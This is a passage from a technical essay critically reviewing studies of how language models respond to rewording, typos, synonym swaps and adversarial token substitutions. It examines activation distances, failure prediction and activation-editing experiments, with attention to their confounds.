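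"Adversarial" describes how the attack picked each token, which need not be related in meaning to the one it replaced. The result therefore doesn't show that meaningful changes do more harm than random ones. If anything, it resembles the finding that a model's most sensitive directions have more effect than random ones, which is true by definition.

The gradient contributes less than even that reading suggests. Chan and colleagues also varied the length of the shortlist for GPT-2 at the 30% rate. With only the gradient's top-ranked candidate, the NLL was 8.91, close to the 8.52 for random tokens. With 100 candidates, it was 11.65. So most of the attack's advantage came from trying many tokens and keeping the one that raised the NLL most. This comparison is rough, because the attack skips replacements that don't raise the NLL, and it may skip more with one candidate. A control that kept the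 worst of 50 random tokens would show how much the gradient contributes.

Replacing a whole token changes the embedding a lot, and the gradient is accurate only for small changes, which may be why the top-ranked replacement had so little effect. The control also doesn't match the size of this change. The estimated damage is the dot product of the gradient and the change in embedding, so tokens whose embeddings are far from the original token's are more likely to make the shortlist.

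Another problem is that the NLL seems to include the replaced tokens. A random token is hard to predict, so it raises the average even if the model handles the rest of the passage as before. If GPT-2 gives a typical random token a probability of one in 400,000, an NLL of 12.9, replacing 5% of the tokens would directly add about 0.45, about half of the observed rise of 0.89.

### Synonyms, random words and typing errors

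In the same experiments, Chan and colleagues also made a comparison that does involve meaning. They replaced some words with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and compared this with five other kinds of edit. They tested all six models, but the table covers only the smallest GPT-2, for which they give the full scores.

| Edit | Rise in NLL at 5% | Rise in NLL at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym for a word | 0.30 | 1.51 |
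| Shuffling a stretch of tokens | 0.46 | 2.10 |
| Random word for a word | 0.76 | 3.46 |
| Random token for a token | 0.89 | 4.65 |
| Typing error (a neighbouring key) | 1.99 | 3.28 |
| Random character for a character | 2.18 | 3.30 |

Random words did 2.3 to 2.6 times as much damage as synonyms. This may seem to conflict with the finding that contrastive directions moved the output more than random ones. The two results are compatible because a contrastive direction represents a change in meaning, while a synonym is meant to preserve meaning.

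It is unclear how much of the gap is due to meaning. Synonyms appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings are probably closer together, and they are easier to predict in place of the original word. WordNet also has no entries for words like "the" and "of", so the synonym edits may have changed fewer words than the stated rate implies.

Typing errors leave the meaning clear to most readers, yet at a 5% rate they did more than twice as much damage as random tokens. The comparison is misleading because the rate for typing errors counts characters, while the rate for random tokens counts tokens. If each letter has a 5% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing an error. A misspelt word may also break into several unfamiliar tokens, so an edit that seems tiny to a reader can change the model's input a lot.

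### How far a paraphrase moves the activations

One way to put edits on a common scale is to measure how far they move the model's activations. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, start from the linear approximation. Take two prompts with the same meaning, let Δh be the difference between their activations at some layer, and let g be the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability there. The change in that log-probability is roughly the dot product of g and Δh, so

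|change in log-probability| ≤ ||g|| × ||Δh||.

Liu and Chu computed both factors for 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 500 questions from each of several datasets and 12 wordings of the instructions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between two versions of a prompt grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank with depth, but not enough to offset this growth, so the bound rose. They conclude that language models do not group prompts with the same meaning the way an image classifier groups pictures of the same class, and that this explains the models' sensitivity to wording.

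The measurements are useful, but I don't think this conclusion follows from them. The two prompts produce one change in log-probability, and it is the same whichever layer the researcher looks at. If the bound rises from layer to layer while the quantity below it stays fixed, the bound is only getting looser. What it leaves out is direction:

change ≈ ||g|| × ||Δh|| × (cosine of the angle between them).

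In 4,096 dimensions, a displacement in a random direction typically changes the output 1/64 as much as one of the same length in the most sensitive direction. So a model can give the same answer to two paraphrases that are far apart in that space.

The comparison with the image classifier is also unfair, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring distances, but a distance of 70 shows that they didn't scale the language models' vectors. Activations generally get longer with depth, so distances between them would grow even if the angles stayed the same. Knowing how far apart prompts with different meanings move would also help, since paraphrases could move apart in absolute terms while becoming closer relative to those prompts.

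Some of the wordings also change the task slightly. Several of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", while others end after the last option. The experiment measures the probability that the next token is the correct letter, and a good model would give that letter a lower probability when the prompt has not yet cued an answer.

Liu and Chu tested whether distance causes the sensitivity by running one prompt, replacing its activation at a chosen layer with the activation from a paraphrase, and letting the model finish. They call this steering. Before steering, the average gap in log-probability between the two prompts was 2.49 for Qwen1.5-4B on a set of science questions.

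| Layer where they overwrote the activation | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 2.49 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 |
| Halfway | 1.06 |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 0.73 |

The gap shrank in every model and dataset. But overwriting an activation removes both the direction and the length of the difference, so the test doesn't show which of them mattered. Later edits would also almost inevitably shrink the gap more. Some gap remains, so the edit presumably left other token positions unchanged, and a later edit leaves fewer layers in which those positions can reintroduce the difference. An edit at the final layer would reduce the gap to zero by construction.

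In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) had earlier linked distance to response quality rather than probability. They gave Llama-2-13b-chat 100 requests, each with ten paraphrases that people had checked, and had a separate model score the responses. For many requests, the best response scored far higher than the worst, sometimes twice as high. They also measured distances between last-token activations at layer 20 of 40. The paraphrase with the worst response tended to be farther from the original request than two paraphrases typically were from each other, and larger distances tended to go with larger drops in score (a rank correlation of 0.36).

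A correlation of 0.36 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The comparison group is also flawed because GPT-4 wrote all the paraphrases, so they may resemble one another more than any of them resembles the original. A better test would compare how far the worst paraphrase is from the original with how far the other nine are.

Their training method gives some evidence that distance is not the only cause. For each request, it searched for the longest push to the activations that kept the model's loss within a set limit. The push grew steadily during the search. With the loosest limit, a loss increase of 0.10, the penalty for breaking the limit kept falling, which implies that the loss stayed within it on average. Activations can evidently move quite far in some directions without much harm.

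### Predicting which rewordings fail

The October 2026 preprint *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* does the most to separate the effects of distance and direction. The experimenters took 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and six published rewrites of each. Some rewrites rearrange the grammar, for example, and others add irrelevant information. For each model, the experimenters kept only the questions it answered correctly in the original wording, and counted each rewrite that led to a wrong answer as a failure. Qwen3-32B failed on 193 of 2,394 rewrites (8.1%) and Gemma 4 31B on 185 of 2,568 (7.2%).

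They predicted failures from three numbers:

- the answer margin, which is the correct option's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong ones, in the original wording
- the displacement, which is how far the rewrite moves the last token's activation at a fairly late layer
- the gain, here meaning the displacement a few layers later divided by the displacement before (an observed ratio for one pair of prompts, unlike ||Jv||)

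A logistic regression combined them into a risk score, and the experimenters tested it on questions and types of rewrite that they hadn't used to fit it. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Model | Margin alone | Margin, displacement and gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.869 | 0.953 |
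| Gemma 4 31B | 0.787 | 0.910 |

The margin alone does much of the work, because a nearly undecided model is easy to tip over.

To remove that effect, the experimenters compared rewrites of the same question. In Qwen, 92 questions had both failed and successful rewrites. When a failed rewrite was paired with a successful one, the failed one had the larger displacement in 68% of pairs and the larger gain in 78%. The odds of failure rose by a factor of 2.5 for each standard deviation of log displacement and 5.5 for each standard deviation of log gain. Failure is therefore linked to distance, as Fu and Barez found, but more strongly to what the next layers do with the displacement.

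That comparison somewhat overstates how well gain predicts. The experimenters measured gain between layers 52 and 54 of Qwen's 64, a window they had picked because it predicted best. Activations that late have probably begun to reflect the model's eventual answer, so a large gain may be a sign that the answer is already changing.

The score did less well on ReClor, a set of reading-comprehension questions, with newly written rewordings. It ranked Qwen's failures with an AUROC of 0.926, but the margin alone reached 0.956. Both figures are imprecise because there were only 15 failures. A variant that replaced the gain with the later displacement reached 0.978, but the experimenters devised it after seeing the first result.

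Some of the MMLU rewrites probably also changed the task. The experimenters had an AI system screen 600 of them, and it rejected 339, including every example from three of the six types. Among rewrites of questions it had originally answered correctly, Qwen failed on 8.6% of those the screener accepted and 7.4% of those it rejected. With 19 failures in one group and 21 in the other, this is no real difference, but there is no sign that changes to the task caused most of the failures. No person has checked the screening.

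### Changing the direction without changing the distance

Prediction can't show whether direction causes the harm, so the experimenters also edited Qwen's activations. They took 72 failed rewrites and moved the activation at layer 54 halfway back to its value under the original wording. This repaired 51% of the failures, compared with 3% for random shifts of the same length and 2% for random shifts at right angles to the correction.

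This comparison is unfair even at equal length, for the same reason as the earlier corrections in Gemma. If the rewrite moved the activation by 10, a correction of length 5 straight back leaves it 5 away from the original, while a push of length 5 at right angles leaves it 11.2 away.

A better experiment holds the distance fixed. Suppose a rewrite displaces the activation by 10 at layer 52, and by layer 54 the displacement has a part of length 12 along the original direction and a part of length 5 perpendicular to it. The total length is √(12² + 5²) = 13, so the gain is 1.3. The perpendicular part can point anywhere in the perpendicular space without changing these numbers. The experimenters kept both lengths but gave this part the direction it had in another rewrite of the same question that had the opposite outcome. As a control, they rotated it by the same angle in random directions.

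| Starting point, 44 questions | Orientation from the opposite outcome | Random orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Failed rewrite becomes correct | 75.0% | 38.6% |
| Successful rewrite becomes wrong | 34.1% | 1.1% |

The bottom row comes closest in this literature to directly answering whether rewording does more harm. At the same displacement and gain, the orientation from a harmful rewrite made about a third of the correct answers wrong, while random orientations made almost none wrong. The top row is consistent with this, because even a random change of orientation corrected many wrong answers, presumably by removing the harmful orientation. Only seven ReClor questions were suitable, and five wrong answers became correct while two correct answers became wrong.

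But the harmful direction came from a rewording that had already failed. The bottom row is therefore evidence that direction matters, but much weaker evidence that rewordings in general point in worse directions than random changes do. The activation at layer 54 may also contain a bias towards a particular answer letter, so the transplant could be copying a wrong answer rather than a disturbance that leads to one.

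A similar experiment in Gemma found no evidence that natural corrections have a special stabilising direction, even though corrections borrowed from other examples did less damage than random pushes. It compared each borrowed correction with its mirror image, a push of equal length that brings the activation equally close to its undisturbed value but points the opposite way in every other respect. The mirror images reduced the later displacement more than the borrowed corrections did, and neither kind repaired failed rewrites in more than 5 of 96 attempts.

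### Repairs in different answer orders

The last set of experiments on Qwen deals with the answer letter. The experimenters edited a smaller part of the network, the attention output of layer 54 at the last token. They computed the difference between this output under the original wording and under the rewrite, then added it to the computation for the rewrite. They call this difference the natural direction because the rewording produced it.

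They tested it on ReClor rewrites with the options in four orders, so that the correct answer was A in one version, B in another, and so on. Only questions that Qwen answered correctly in all four orders under the original wording counted. Among 2,152 combinations of rewrite and order there were 37 failures, from 32 rewrites of 23 questions. For each failure they tried the natural direction once and each control four times:

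| Direction added | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| Natural direction | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| From another question with the same correct letter | 10 of 148 (7%) |
| From another question with a different correct letter | 4 of 148 (3%) |
| Random | 0 of 148 |

For each failure, all the edits had the same length, and so did the attention outputs they produced. The same-letter row shows that a general push towards a letter such as B explains only a small part of the effect.

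Because these are repairs, they show that undoing a particular change helps more than an unrelated push does, but not that adding such a change to a prompt that already works hurts more than a random push. The experimenters also ran the edit in reverse on the original wording. Their main score favoured the natural direction in all 37 cases, but it averages the repair and the damage.

The advantage disappears when harmless rewrites are included. In an earlier test with 244 rewrites, only three of them failures, the natural direction scored no better than random ones for any of three types of rewrite. On 621 rewrites of new questions, the average advantage was again indistinguishable from zero, although the natural direction repaired 13 of the 27 failures and random ones repaired none in 108 attempts. This is because rewording often raises the answer margin. In the data used to choose the method,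 160 successful rewrites had raised it and 154 had lowered it. Undoing the helpful rewrites does harm, which roughly cancels the benefit of undoing the others.

On average, rewording a prompt doesn't push the model in a worse direction than a random change does. A minority of rewordings do, and those are the ones users notice.

The harm also usually depended on the order of the answer options. Of the 32 rewrites that failed at all, 28 failed in only one order, three in two, one in three, and none in all four. If a rewording added a vector that was harmful regardless of context, moving the correct option from B to C should not have restored the correct answer. If the 37 failures had been spread at random across rewrites and orders, we would expect about one rewrite to fail more than once. Four did, so some rewordings are riskier than others, but the difference is too small to suggest a single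 cause.

This is good but not conclusive evidence against a universal harmful direction. The answer margin differs between orders, so a rewrite could push the model in the same direction every time but change its answer only where the margin was smallest. The experimenters also calculated a new correction for each order and didn't test whether a correction from one order works in the others. Their sample is small, and one AI model both wrote and screened the rewrites.

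These edits also differ in effect from real rewording. In 601 pairs of prompts, changing the whole prompt shifted the answer margin by 1.15 on average. Replacing only the last token's activation at layer 54 shifted it by 0.90, and for a typical pair the two shifts differed by 0.39, so even a perfect account of one position would miss part of the effect of rewording.

### Shifts that many rewordings share

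Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) found in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* that changing a prompt's formatting, or adding typing errors, markup or invisible characters, can shift a model's logits by a systematic amount on average. They tested Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B. In a classification task with two labels, subtracting a constant from the logits can then recover some of the lost accuracy. For example, if the alterations lower the score for "yes" by 0.5 on average, adding 0.5 back corrects the answers that this shift had changed.

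Liu and Chu's results suggest the same thing. In nine of their 11 models, the wording of the instructions accounted for more of the variation in the logits than the question did.

Random pushes can also produce a shared shift, so a shared shift does not show that the pushes have a harmful direction in common. Suppose a logit equals −x² and the input is at x = 0. Pushes of +1 and −1 both lower the logit by 1, so the average shift is −1 even though the average push is zero. Zhou and colleagues model the alterations as random noise in their theory. A constant correction can therefore work even when the individual pushes point in unrelated directions.

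Correcting for the shift with a constant won't always work. Zhou and colleagues found some tasks where a constant couldn't undo the harm the shift did, and others where the altered prompts did better than the originals. They also ran their main tests only on tasks where the alterations had lowered accuracy by more than 1%, so a harmful average shift is more likely in their sample than in general use.
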